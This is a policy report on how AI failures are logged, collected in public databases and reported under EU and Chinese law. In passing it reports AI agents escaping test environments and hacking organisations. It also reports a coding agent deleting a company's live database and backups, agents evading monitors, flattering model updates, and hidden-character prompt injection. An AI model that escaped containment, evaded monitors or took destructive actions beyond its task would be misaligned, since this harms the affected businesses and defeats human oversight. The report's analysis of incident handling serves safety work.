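- Recover: (7) check and tighten containment before restarting the agent.
- Report: (8) work with those affected; (9) tell the government; (10) publish information about the incident.

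The technical controls begin with the familiar security principle of giving an agent only the access its task requires. That alone would have protected the invoices. NIST, NSA and CISA also advise developers to state the limits of the task in the agent's instructions, restrict its network access to a list of approved destinations where possible, and send the traffic through a monitored gateway. Developers should look for ways an agent could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or run a model without supervision. They should also expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations, including ones nobody has noticed.

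To prepare, a developer should define what counts as an incident or near miss, set up a severity score, run drills, and open a channel for outsiders to report problems. Drawing on Amazon's experience with customers, Saul (2026) similarly advises companies to list the accounts and keys their software uses, map their data flows, document how the system fails, and work out in advance which parts they can isolate without breaking the rest.

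*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the guidance warns against relying solely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. But Chris Painter, president of the AI testing nonprofit METR, told Congress in October 2026 that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI monitors in their test environments, because there is too much data for people to read. Experts who spoke to Johnson's publication favoured combining human oversight, technical controls and AI. An agent that evades or disables its monitor may leave no alert for anyone to record in the failure log.

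The guidance also calls for policies on when to take a model or test offline. Johnson reports that, under the guidance, executives should be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, and should make them only after hearing the risks. This matters because an engineer who has just contained an incident may be under pressure to restart a delayed test.

None of the ten practices is a separate after-action review. The closest are analysing the evidence and strengthening containment before a restart, so a developer could follow the headings without asking why its organisation let the failure happen. The agencies' guidance also includes control incidents that affect nobody outside the company, but an NSA press release of 20 October 2026 describes such incidents as actions "with real-world impacts". A developer that used the press release's wording for its log would leave out many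 failures that happen during testing.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders know little about how the leading AI companies handle their own failures. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute looked for companies' frameworks for reporting serious incidents and recorded "No information found" for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The companies may well have had internal procedures they did not publish.

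OpenAI told the institute in its survey response that it had formal response plans, some specific to AI safety, with escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call engineers. It said it could quickly roll a model back to an earlier version worldwide, and had done so after an update made GPT-4o too flattering. The Chinese developer Z.ai reported that it could do the same within 12 hours and had tested this in the past year. It also reported a live emergency drill, a named incident commander and a 24-hour duty roster.

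These answers mostly describe how the companies respond to incidents. In the answers as the institute printed them, neither company gave its severity scale, the number of incidents in its log, or the share of corrective actions it had completed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published reports, some quite detailed, on misuse of their models by criminals and state-backed groups, but a company can publish such reports without revealing much about its own mistakes.

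Developers disclosed more about their failures in 2026. Johnson reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. But outsiders can't learn from an account of one breach how the company logs its other failures, or how many there were. Many companies that use AI may be less prepared than its developers. *Thought for the week* (Hengesbaugh, 2026), a lawyer's opinion piece, suggests that few organisations have updated their response plans for AI incidents.

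### Is a good log enough?

For most failures, a good internal log is probably enough. If the cause is an expired key, for example, only the engineers who can replace it need to know. An engineer can open an entry within minutes, without waiting for a lawyer to classify the event. The entry can include the full trace and a frank discussion that the company would not send to a regulator. A log can also hold more small failures and near misses than any authority could read, as Microsoft's hundreds of thousands of records suggest.

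The stronger claim is that a good internal log is enough even for serious failures. This is true only if the developer notices the failure, records it candidly and acts on it, and no one else needs to know about it.

Developers don't notice every failure. According to Johnson, many researchers at frontier AI companies thought it possible that hundreds or even thousands of further escapes from test environments had occurred in the summer of 2026. This is a guess about undetected events, but the companies' own researchers can't rule it out, which suggests that the monitoring is poor. Sidhu and colleagues add that the signs of a failure may be spread across a developer, a cloud provider and the businesses that build on the model, so that no single company sees them all. Defenders of internal logs can answer that a legal duty to report wouldn't reveal an unnoticed failure either, and that a company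 can set up better monitors and a channel for complaints without one. But such a channel would have been little use to the accounting firm's clients, who may not have known that an AI agent was involved.

The best argument for keeping a log internal is that engineers can write more candidly. A company can promise not to punish an engineer who admits that nobody reviewed the permissions, but it can't guarantee that the admission will stay out of court. Candour may also suffer if the manager who approves the severity level is responsible for the launch date. A well-designed reporting regime can avoid making engineers even more guarded by collecting the facts of an incident and leaving the engineers' discussion of them with the company. How far the law should protect those internal records is a separate question.

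The evidence on whether companies act on their logs is mixed. OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering update shows that a developer can reverse a mistake it finds in its own model. The gap at Microsoft between incidents caused by code bugs and incidents resolved by code fixes is less reassuring, but Chen and colleagues recorded how engineers ended each incident, so some permanent repairs may have come later. Outsiders can't tell whether a company has made the repairs its logs call for. If it leaves a corrective action open for a year because the work would delay a product, only its own managers can object.

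Even a company that noticed, honestly recorded and promptly fixed every failure would have information that other people need. One fix that Chen and colleagues describe dealt with characters that are invisible on the screen but that a language model can read. An attacker could use them to hide instructions in a user's request, so Microsoft's engineers added a few lines of code to remove them. Any other developer whose model reads the same characters may have the same weakness, but it won't learn about it from an entry in Microsoft's log. Similarly, someone has to tell the accounting firm's clients that the originals of 300 invoices are gone, so that they can send copies.

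## What public incident databases collect

Unlike companies' internal failure logs, public incident databases are open to anyone. They cover thousands of events in many industries, but they rarely include the causes because they rely mostly on news stories.

### Five collections

The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020, two years after its founder, Sean McGregor, began work on it. A small nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors attach it to an existing incident or open a new one.

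*The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) gives the AI Incident Database's total as 6,173 reports in May 2026. Editors number incidents as they add them, and by mid-November the database's home page had reached Incident 1828. The pace has picked up, from 101 new incidents in Atherton's roundup for August to October 2025 to 108 in the next roundup and 148 in the one for May to July 2026. Over those twelve months, the numbers ran from 1153 to 1618, a total of 466 new incidents.

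That figure counts incidents added in a year, some of which happened much earlier. The latest roundup, for example, includes a February 2023 case in which Google's earthquake alerts reportedly failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. Stanford University's AI Index instead counts the database's incidents by the year they happened, but totals for past years may change as editors add old cases, according to Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026).

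Editors also compile the AIAAIC Repository by hand. It began in 2019 and includes controversies as well as incidents, so a public dispute over a city's facial recognition cameras could have an entry even if the cameras had not misidentified anyone. It is similar in size to the AI Incident Database. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) used 1,478 entries from AIAAIC, 1,200 from the AI Incident Database and 7,027 from the OECD's monitor.

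The OECD launched its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* in 2023, and the process is mostly automated. Software gathers news articles, groups those about the same event, and generates a summary, labels and a reason for calling the event an incident or a hazard. The monitor listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026 and about 19,565 by early December. It added more entries in under three months than the AI Incident Database has collected in eight years.

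Many of these entries don't describe anything an AI system did. Of the first 17 entries on the monitor's page in early December, nine were hazards, and seven of those were warnings or forecasts, including Elon Musk's warning that AI could lead to human extinction. The OECD labels the monitor a beta version and accurately describes it as a monitor of "media discourse".

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched both collections for cases from 2025 in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The OECD's monitor produced 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories. The AI Incident Database produced 12 matches, six of them individual cases. The OECD's much larger collection therefore yielded fewer distinct cases, although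 the numbers are very small and the two searches used different methods.

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) collects weaknesses in AI systems. An entry might describe a kind of prompt that makes a model reveal private data, whether or not anyone has used it to do harm. Most definitions would class such an entry as a hazard or an issue, so adding AVID's entries to a count of incidents would mix the categories. Wei and Heim group AVID with the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC because all three depend on voluntary submissions from the public.

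The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database. Large language models process the reports and classify them under five schemes, according to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). No person routinely reviews the labels, so MIT ran a pilot study comparing eight language models with expert reviewers. Better models could make the labels more reliable, but the tracker would still lack any incidents that the database missed.

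### One incident under four schemes

In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and all its backups. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 through the coding tool Cursor and had misinterpreted a routine task. The company and its customers suffered a 30-hour outage and lost a significant amount of data.

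Researchers could classify this incident under four schemes. The harm framework from CSET, a Georgetown research centre, covers the damage done. The Goals, Methods and Failures scheme (GMF) covers what the system was for, how it worked and what went wrong technically. MIT has one scheme for causes and another for areas of risk, called domains. The labels below are one reasonable reading of the public account.

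| Scheme | What it classifies | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| CSET harm framework | Whether harm is tangible, whether it has occurred, and its type | Tangible; occurred; financial loss |
| GMF | The system's goal, its technology and the technical cause of failure | Writing code; large language model; misread task |
| MIT causal scheme | Who or what caused the harm, whether on purpose, and when | The AI system; unintentional; after release |
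| MIT domain scheme | Seven domains of risk, split into 24 subdomains | AI system safety, failures and limitations |

The CSET labels are the easiest to defend because an outage and lost data are observable. The GMF cause is much less certain. The agent misread its task, but it also had access that let it delete the backups, which an investigator might consider the more important cause. GMF lets a classifier mark each label as "known" or "potential", and "potential" is the safer choice here. Even the label "unintentional" is debatable, since the agent chose to delete the database although nobody at PocketOS wanted it to.

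A technical label may also explain very little. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minority groups, which a classifier using GMF attributed to "distributional bias", meaning roughly that the training data was skewed. Another developer trying to prevent a similar incident would want to know where the data came from and why nobody had caught the problem in testing, but news coverage seldom includes either.

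The AI Incident Database hosts the CSET, GMF and MIT schemes side by side, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of these schemes to the full database. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* came close, using a language model to classify under both MIT schemes all 1,200 incidents that the database held in October 2025. The database has since added about 600 more.

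Because only some incidents have these labels, a chart of them may not represent the rest. If editors classified the famous cases first, for example, the chart would overrepresent those cases. Sidhu and colleagues also point out that a scheme based on the technology of a decade ago would now put most incidents under "other", but changing the categories every year would make it impossible to show long trends.

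### The OECD and CSET report forms

A classifier can only work with the information in a report. In February 2025 the OECD proposed a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, and CSET published a list of components for a mandatory regime the same year. McGregor (2026) writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that the OECD built on earlier efforts the AI Incident Database had contributed to, and that the OECD framework led to work on incident standards at the standards bodies ETSI and ISO.

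The table is based on Sidhu and colleagues' comparison of the two forms.

| Subject | OECD | CSET |
|---|---|---|
| System | The setting in which people used it, its autonomy, and whether several AI systems interacted | Technical documents, such as model cards and datasheets |
| Cause | Direct cause or contributing factor; overreliance, misuse or human error; failures in the data, model or system | Detailed categories from the start, with technical data and the surrounding circumstances |
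| Harm | Type, severity and the groups affected, such as children, trade unions or businesses | Type and severity, plus how often the harm occurs, whether anyone can repair it, and how much choice people had about exposure |

The forms would record different facts about PocketOS. The OECD's would record that the agent acted autonomously and that the harm fell on businesses. CSET's would include the documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 and note that PocketOS's customers had little say in whether a coding agent could reach their data. An outsider could fill in much of the OECD's form from news stories, but the technical parts of CSET's require access to the company's documents. That requirement is reasonable because companies would have to complete CSET's form by law.

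Sidhu and colleagues note that a reporter may not yet know how many people a failure has harmed or whether the damage can be repaired, and suggest making such questions optional or saving them for a later report. There has been little work on helping members of the public report incidents, and they may not know which model they were using.

### What the entries are good for

A single well-documented incident can show that a kind of harm is possible. A company about to give a coding agent access to its live systems can learn from the PocketOS incident to keep its backups out of the agent's reach. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a newer collection devoted to AI agents, bases test scenarios on disclosed incidents so that developers can check whether their own agents would fail in the same way.

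The databases also record many kinds of harm. Atherton sorted the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026 into ten groups. The largest were scams and impersonation (27); political influence (25); errors in legal documents, journalism and other formal records (19); and failures of robots, vehicles and other physical systems (18). In several of the formal-records incidents, lawyers filed briefs with invented citations. A law firm could use these cases to persuade its staff to check every reference.

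The group sizes don't reliably show which harms are most common. Atherton warns that they partly reflect what editors happened to research. While looking into reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo, Atherton searched back through the local press and found many older cases that foreign media had barely covered. At least 15 of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. A similar search in a dozen other small countries might well find just as many.

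### Why a rising count need not mean rising danger

The number of incidents in a database depends on how often people use AI, how often it harms them, and how much of that harm reaches the news. A chatbot's incident count could therefore rise fourfold even as the chatbot becomes safer, if its use or news coverage of its harms grows enough.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
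| Conversations that cause harm | 100 | 200 |
| Harm per 10,000 conversations | 1 | 0.5 |
| Share of harms that reach the news | 10% | 20% |
| Incidents in the database | 10 | 40 |

Each conversation in the second year is half as dangerous as in the first, but twice as many people are harmed because use has grown fourfold. The press is also paying more attention, so someone who saw only the last row would think the problem had become four times worse. If journalists lost interest in chatbots, the count could fall while the danger grew.

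Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these effects for American chatbot users who talk about suicide or self-harm. They extended OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent to other companies' chatbots, which gave about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then used OpenAI's tests of how often its models responded badly to estimate about 2.4 million bad responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

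On these figures, the number of bad responses rose by about 70% while the share of conversations that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%. The researchers estimated a 58.6% probability that use was growing while harm per conversation was falling, and a 9.8% probability that both were rising. They otherwise considered the trend unclassifiable.

These estimates are rough. OpenAI ran its tests on deliberately difficult conversations, so the true share of bad responses was probably lower in both years. OpenAI also has an interest in the result, and other companies' chatbots may behave differently. But no one could have made even a rough estimate from the databases alone, because they don't record the conversations that went well.

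Another problem is that incidents vary widely in size. In the same study, a language model estimated the number of harmful conversations behind each matching entry in the AI Incident Database. The estimates totaled two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Two entries accounted for nearly all of the increase. One was based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking, and the other on an assessment of harmful chatbot personas on several platforms.

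Press-based data can be checked against compulsory reports in California, where companies that test self-driving cars must report every collision to the state within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compares these reports with the self-driving car incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The state received up to 22 reports a month, while the database never had more than four incidents in a month and often had none. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.123, on a scale where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none, and allowing for late news coverage barely raised it.

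The comparison is slightly unfair because the database's series includes some incidents outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision, and its editors don't try to record every minor collision. Even so, someone who used the database to judge whether collisions were becoming more common would have learned almost nothing. McGregor, who founded the database, co-wrote the paper and so accepts this limit.

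In early 2026 Atherton wrote on the database's blog that deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later the *Guardian* reported in a headline that a study had found such fraud on an industrial scale. In their paper, McGregor and his co-authors treat this as a sign of how much the public wants such judgements, and of the responsibility to get them right. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, published two months after that paper, McGregor lists the *Guardian* story among the database's achievements.

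### What the databases miss

The AI Incident Database is modelled on aviation databases. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, point out that specialist teams investigate accidents extensively before they enter the records of the US National Transportation Safety Board. An editor of AI incidents, however, has only press coverage and perhaps a company statement. Richards and her colleagues accept that this limited information makes the database a weak tool for learning about technical failures.

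They argue that the data is more useful for studying what happens after an incident, such as who responds, who accepts responsibility and what the public expects of them. They found that having an identifiable responsible party does not necessarily lead to more accountability. The data suits this kind of study because journalists record public reactions, but it leaves out anything a company does quietly. *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, which classifies responses to incidents, states that its results cover only responses that are publicly documented and visible in the media.

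Press coverage also favours some companies and countries. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents and what companies told their investors about such risks, notes that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking organisations. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. That may reflect ChatGPT's fame as much as its safety. A small firm whose Portuguese-language hiring software wrongly rejects applicants is much less likely to appear.

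Mengesha and colleagues note that sudden, dramatic events get more coverage than slow or widespread ones. For harms that are very common, such as sexual deepfakes, or too private for most victims to report, they recommend using surveys and data from platform companies instead of incident reports.

These databases hold particularly little information about AI agents. According to *The Agent Incident Registry*, the AI Incident Database has optional fields for a system's autonomy and the causes of a failure, while the OECD's monitor, AIAAIC and the MIT tracker don't explicitly record how an agent failed. The paper's new registry requires such fields. But like the others, it relies on disclosed incidents, so its editors may often lack the information to fill them in.

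McGregor responds to complaints about gaps by saying that the database was never meant to be the only collection. He expected companies and governments to build and share their own, and admits that this has not happened as he hoped. He blames companies' fear of lawsuits and governments' reluctance to start a political fight with powerful firms. Many companies do keep what he calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which contain some of the same information.

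He recommends that governments start with security incidents, where officials already have working systems and companies are more willing to cooperate. This is realistic, but it would leave out most of what the AI Incident Database now contains. Atherton placed only 11 of the 148 incidents in the May to July roundup in his group for AI agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse.

The shortage of money limits what the editors can do about the remaining gaps. McGregor (2026) reports in *Funding the AIID* that the database had more than 400,000 active users in 2025 and that its hosting costs jumped that December. He hopes to fund the database through sponsorship from companies that sell AI safety and compliance services. Sponsors would get early access to the data and direct input into the database's development. They would also have a commercial interest in how serious AI incidents appear,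 so the editors would need to keep them out of decisions about what counts as an incident.

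## Legal duties in the European Union, China and other jurisdictions

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes two separate duties to report serious AI incidents. Article 73 covers AI systems with high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications. Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude. As of December 2026, only Article 55 has much practical effect, because the EU has postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. China combines rules on illegal content with very short deadlines for reporting cybersecurity incidents. Elsewhere, reporting duties mostly come from laws that predate general-purpose AI.

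### Four kinds of harm

Both EU duties depend on the term "serious incident". Under the Act's definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, it is an event or malfunction involving AI that "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of four harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
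- serious harm to property or the environment.

The list resembles the OECD's, but three of the four harms must be serious, while the rights category, as worded, has no such threshold. A hiring tool that illegally rejects one applicant because of her religion could meet the definition, while a tool that wastes a day's work for thousands of people might not. The harm must also have happened, so near misses don't count.

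Under the European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents, an AI system can have an incident or malfunction without breaking down. The guidance's examples include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*.

### High-risk systems under Article 73

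The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists high-risk uses that include exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring, robot-assisted surgery and safety components in transport. Clearing out a shared drive is not on the list, so Article 73 would not have applied, regardless of how many invoices were lost.

The provider of a high-risk system, meaning the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority (the national body that checks products on sale) in the country where the incident occurred. Under *Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the provider generally has 15 days to report, or 10 days if someone has died. The limit is two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure or is a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several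 member states.

These periods are maximums and start when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. A provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. It may send an incomplete report first and a complete one later.

The provider then has to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has told the authority, it may not investigate in any way that alters the system and could obscure the causes. This rule protects the evidence, but its wording covers only investigations. It is unclear whether the rule would also stop an engineer from restoring an earlier version before the authority has been told, while the system is still harming people. The authority has seven days from receiving the report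 to take appropriate measures, and must immediately tell the Commission about every serious incident, whether or not it has acted.

Providers of some high-risk AI systems have a narrower duty to report. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the AI Act generally requires them to report only breaches of fundamental rights if their systems are already subject to equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, such as NIS2 on cybersecurity and DORA on the digital resilience of financial firms. Article 73 sets the same limit for AI in medical devices. If a diagnostic tool contributes to a patient's death, for example, the provider reports it under the medical device rules. Companies therefore avoid filing the same report twice, but reports of AI failures are spread across several regulators.

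The European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)*, has boxes for initial, follow-up and final reports. In a final report, a company can indicate that the incident was not reportable after all and explain why, so a company that is unsure can report early and correct itself later. The form also has separate fields for the date the company detected the incident and the date it realised it had to report, so an authority could see how long the decision took. It states that submitting a report is not a conclusion that the system failed or caused the incident.

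### Powerful models under Article 55

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act presumes a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the developer of such a model must track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate.

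The Act doesn't say how many days amount to undue delay. The deadlines are in the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission accepts as an adequate way to show compliance. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025. A company that hasn't signed must still report under Article 55, but it can more easily dispute how quickly.

The Code's deadlines match those of Article 73 for the harms in the Act's definition, and add one for cybersecurity.

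| | Article 73 | Article 55 and the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Provider of a high-risk system | Developer of a model with systemic risk |
| Usual recipient | National market surveillance authority | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate category | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
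| Other harms in the definition | 15 days | 15 days |
| Later reports | A complete report, with no fixed date | Every 4 weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolution |
| Practical start | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

The Code's reporting periods start when the developer learns that its model was involved in an incident. The initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the developer's response, and any action it recommends to the authorities. The developer has to record which of these details it doesn't know. It can submit the root-cause analysis later, along with any related patterns it has noticed since releasing the model, such as patterns in near-miss data.

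act legal adds that developers may group similar incidents in one report if they meet the deadline for the earliest. This partly solves the problem of how to count repeated failures. Developers must also keep their records for at least five years. Because evidence is easy to lose or overwrite, the Commission expects them to track relevant information before anything serious happens, so a reporting duty also becomes a duty to keep a decent internal log.

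The Code's obligations cover a model's whole life, including its development, whereas Article 73 covers only systems that are already on the market. The Code could therefore apply when an AI agent breaks out of a test before release, but Article 73 would not.

The Commission has published a separate template for these reports. It states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though the law firm act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. The firm also notes that the template has no clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, even though the system is based on staged reports. The draft form for high-risk systems has one.

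### What is in force

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the AI Act was due to apply. It postponed the rules for classifying high-risk systems, and the main requirements for them, to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

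The Omnibus doesn't list Article 73 among the postponed provisions, so the duty to report formally began on 2 August 2026. But the duty applies only to providers of high-risk systems, and it is hard to tell which systems qualify before the classification rules take effect. In its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, Latvijas Banka, the central bank of Latvia, gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the dates for the reporting duty also. That reading is sensible, although the Omnibus would have been clearer if it had included those dates for Article 73.

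Even then, many systems will remain outside the rules. Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system that is on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. The company can keep selling new copies without bringing the system under the Act. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore avoid the reporting duty for years if its maker made no significant design changes. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.

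The Omnibus also removed machinery from the direct scope of Article 73. The Commission has to write matching requirements into the EU's machinery rules, to apply by August 2028. Cars and aircraft were already outside the direct scope of Article 73 because they have their own safety laws.

The European Commission does not appear to have finished its guidance on Article 73, which the Act required it to issue by 2 August 2025. It published a draft that September, and its announcement, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, invited comments until 7 November. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. Latvijas Banka still listed the guidance as a draft after the Omnibus had passed.

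Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, along with the rest of the chapter on general-purpose models, according to the amended text of *Article 113*. The Commission's power to fine developers of these models began a year later. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The maximum fine for a model developer is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% would be $1.5 billion. The Act sets the same ceiling for providers of high-risk systems that breach their main duties, except that for smaller providers the ceiling is the lower of the two amounts.

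The Omnibus gives the AI Office further powers over high-risk systems if the same company, or group of companies, makes both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. The company then reports serious incidents to the AI Office, which passes the information to the national authority. Exceptions include critical infrastructure, regulated products and some systems in policing, finance and the courts. The AI Office also receives reports about high-risk systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. It can inspect offices, order companies to keep documents, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on those that obstruct an investigation.

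How far the Commission will use its powers over model developers is still uncertain. In November 2026, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission had to ask for the number of incidents, which suggests that the reports it had received were incomplete. The same month, three civil society groups and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. They also wanted the EU to be able to check developers' claims itself, because the most demanding obligations depend on what developers declare.

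### One death, two reports

Suppose a city's ambulance service uses software to rank emergency calls, which is a high-risk use. A small company has sold the software since January 2028, and it runs on another company's large language model. On Monday 6 March 2028, the software ranks a man's chest pain as low priority. The dispatcher accepts the ranking, the ambulance takes 50 minutes to arrive, and the man dies.

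On Wednesday the ambulance service reviews the call and informs the software company, as the Act requires. Both suspect that the ranking contributed to the death, so the software company has to report to the national authority straight away, and by 18 March at the latest. Its first report can describe the call and the software version, and state that nobody yet knows why the ranking was so low.

Article 73 doesn't require the software company to tell the developer of the language model about any of this. Suppose the developer finds out on 20 March, when the software company's engineers ask for help. If it follows the Code, its initial report must reach the AI Office within ten days, by 30 March, and it must send an update by 27 April. If the two companies resolve the problem on 15 May, the final report is due by 14 July. That report must describe the model outputs that led to the death and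 the factors behind them.

The two reports may disagree. The software company might say that the model misunderstood "a tight feeling", while the model's developer might say that the software company had instructed the model to rank no more than a tenth of calls as urgent. Neither company has all the evidence, so someone has to compare the reports. The Commission is well placed to do this, because the national authority must tell it about the incident and its AI Office already has the developer's report. If one company had made both the software and the model, both reports would have gone to the AI Office.

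If the man had died in December 2026, in practice only the model's developer would have had a duty to report under the AI Act, and the developer is the company least likely to learn that a single ambulance arrived late.

### "Directly or indirectly"

The ambulance software didn't kill anyone directly, since a dispatcher could have overruled it. But Seghir and van den Broek, consultants at RSM Netherlands, report that under the Commission's draft guidance an indirect causal link is enough to require a report. This is a reasonable reading, because many high-risk systems only advise people, and a provider that could always blame the person who took the advice would rarely have to report anything.

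The limits of an indirect link are less clear. Suppose a credit-scoring tool wrongly refuses a loan to a shopkeeper. Her shop closes, she becomes severely depressed, and six months later she is in hospital. The refusal may well have contributed to her illness, but so did many other things, and the company behind the tool is unlikely to know that she is ill.

The phrase also doesn't make clear what happens if the harm would have occurred anyway. The man with chest pain might have died even if the ambulance had arrived in eight minutes. A doctor might need weeks to decide this, but the software company has ten days to report. Because suspicion is enough after a death, the company should report. If the doctor later rules out any effect, it should use the option on the draft form to say that the incident was not reportable.

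A further difficulty affects only Article 55, which covers models, while the Act defines a serious incident in terms of AI systems, as *AI Act Incident Notification* points out. A language model becomes part of a system when someone builds an application around it. This has clearly happened with the ambulance software, but it is less clear whether a model that its developer is still testing is part of a system.

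In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI informed the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. An agent could, for example, break into a company's server and read some files without seriously harming anyone's health, property or rights. The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but a voluntary code can't add a fifth harm to the Act's definition. California's law, by contrast, covers some dangerous deception by a model before any harm occurs.

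Other EU laws may cover part of this gap. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of products with digital elements have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with a first warning due within 24 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. If an attacker used hidden text in an invoice to make an AI product delete files, the manufacturer might have to report the vulnerability even if the AI Act required nothing. But the duty concerns the security of the manufacturer's own product, so it doesn't fit an agent that works as built and breaks into someone else's server.

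### China

China has had reporting rules for chatbots and other generative AI since August 2023, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must give users a convenient way to complain, publish their complaint procedure and response times, and handle complaints promptly. These complaints feed the provider's internal log but don't by themselves inform the government.

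Providers must report to the authorities mainly when they discover illegal content. They must also stop generating and transmitting the content, remove it and correct the model (for example, by further training). If they find someone using the service for illegal activities, they must warn the user or restrict the service, keep records and report the activity. The measures require prompt action but set no specific deadline.

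China's trigger for reporting is very different from the EU's. A chatbot answer that Chinese law bans as subversive is reportable even if it hurts nobody, while a chatbot that tells a patient the wrong dose of a medicine may cause serious harm without producing anything the authorities would class as illegal. The Chinese rules can catch some problems before they do damage, but they serve political control of information as well as safety.

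China's fixed deadlines for reporting incidents come from cybersecurity law. The National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures, which took effect on 1 November 2025, cover network operators in general, including companies that run AI services online. Operators must report incidents in the top three of four grades. An incident reaches the third grade if, for example, it exposes the personal data of more than a million people or causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000). Most companies then have four hours to inform the provincial internet regulator, while operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report.

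The causes can include attacks, human error and software defects. If an AI agent deleted a Chinese company's live database, as a coding agent did to PocketOS, and the losses were large enough, the company would have to report the incident within four hours. The EU's AI Act allows up to 15 days for reporting serious harm to property. Within four hours, the company could report that a service is down and ask for help, but investigators would rarely know why the agent deleted the database. The Chinese rules let the company report what it knows and add the rest later. It has 30 days after dealing with the incident to send a full account of the causes, the response and the lessons.

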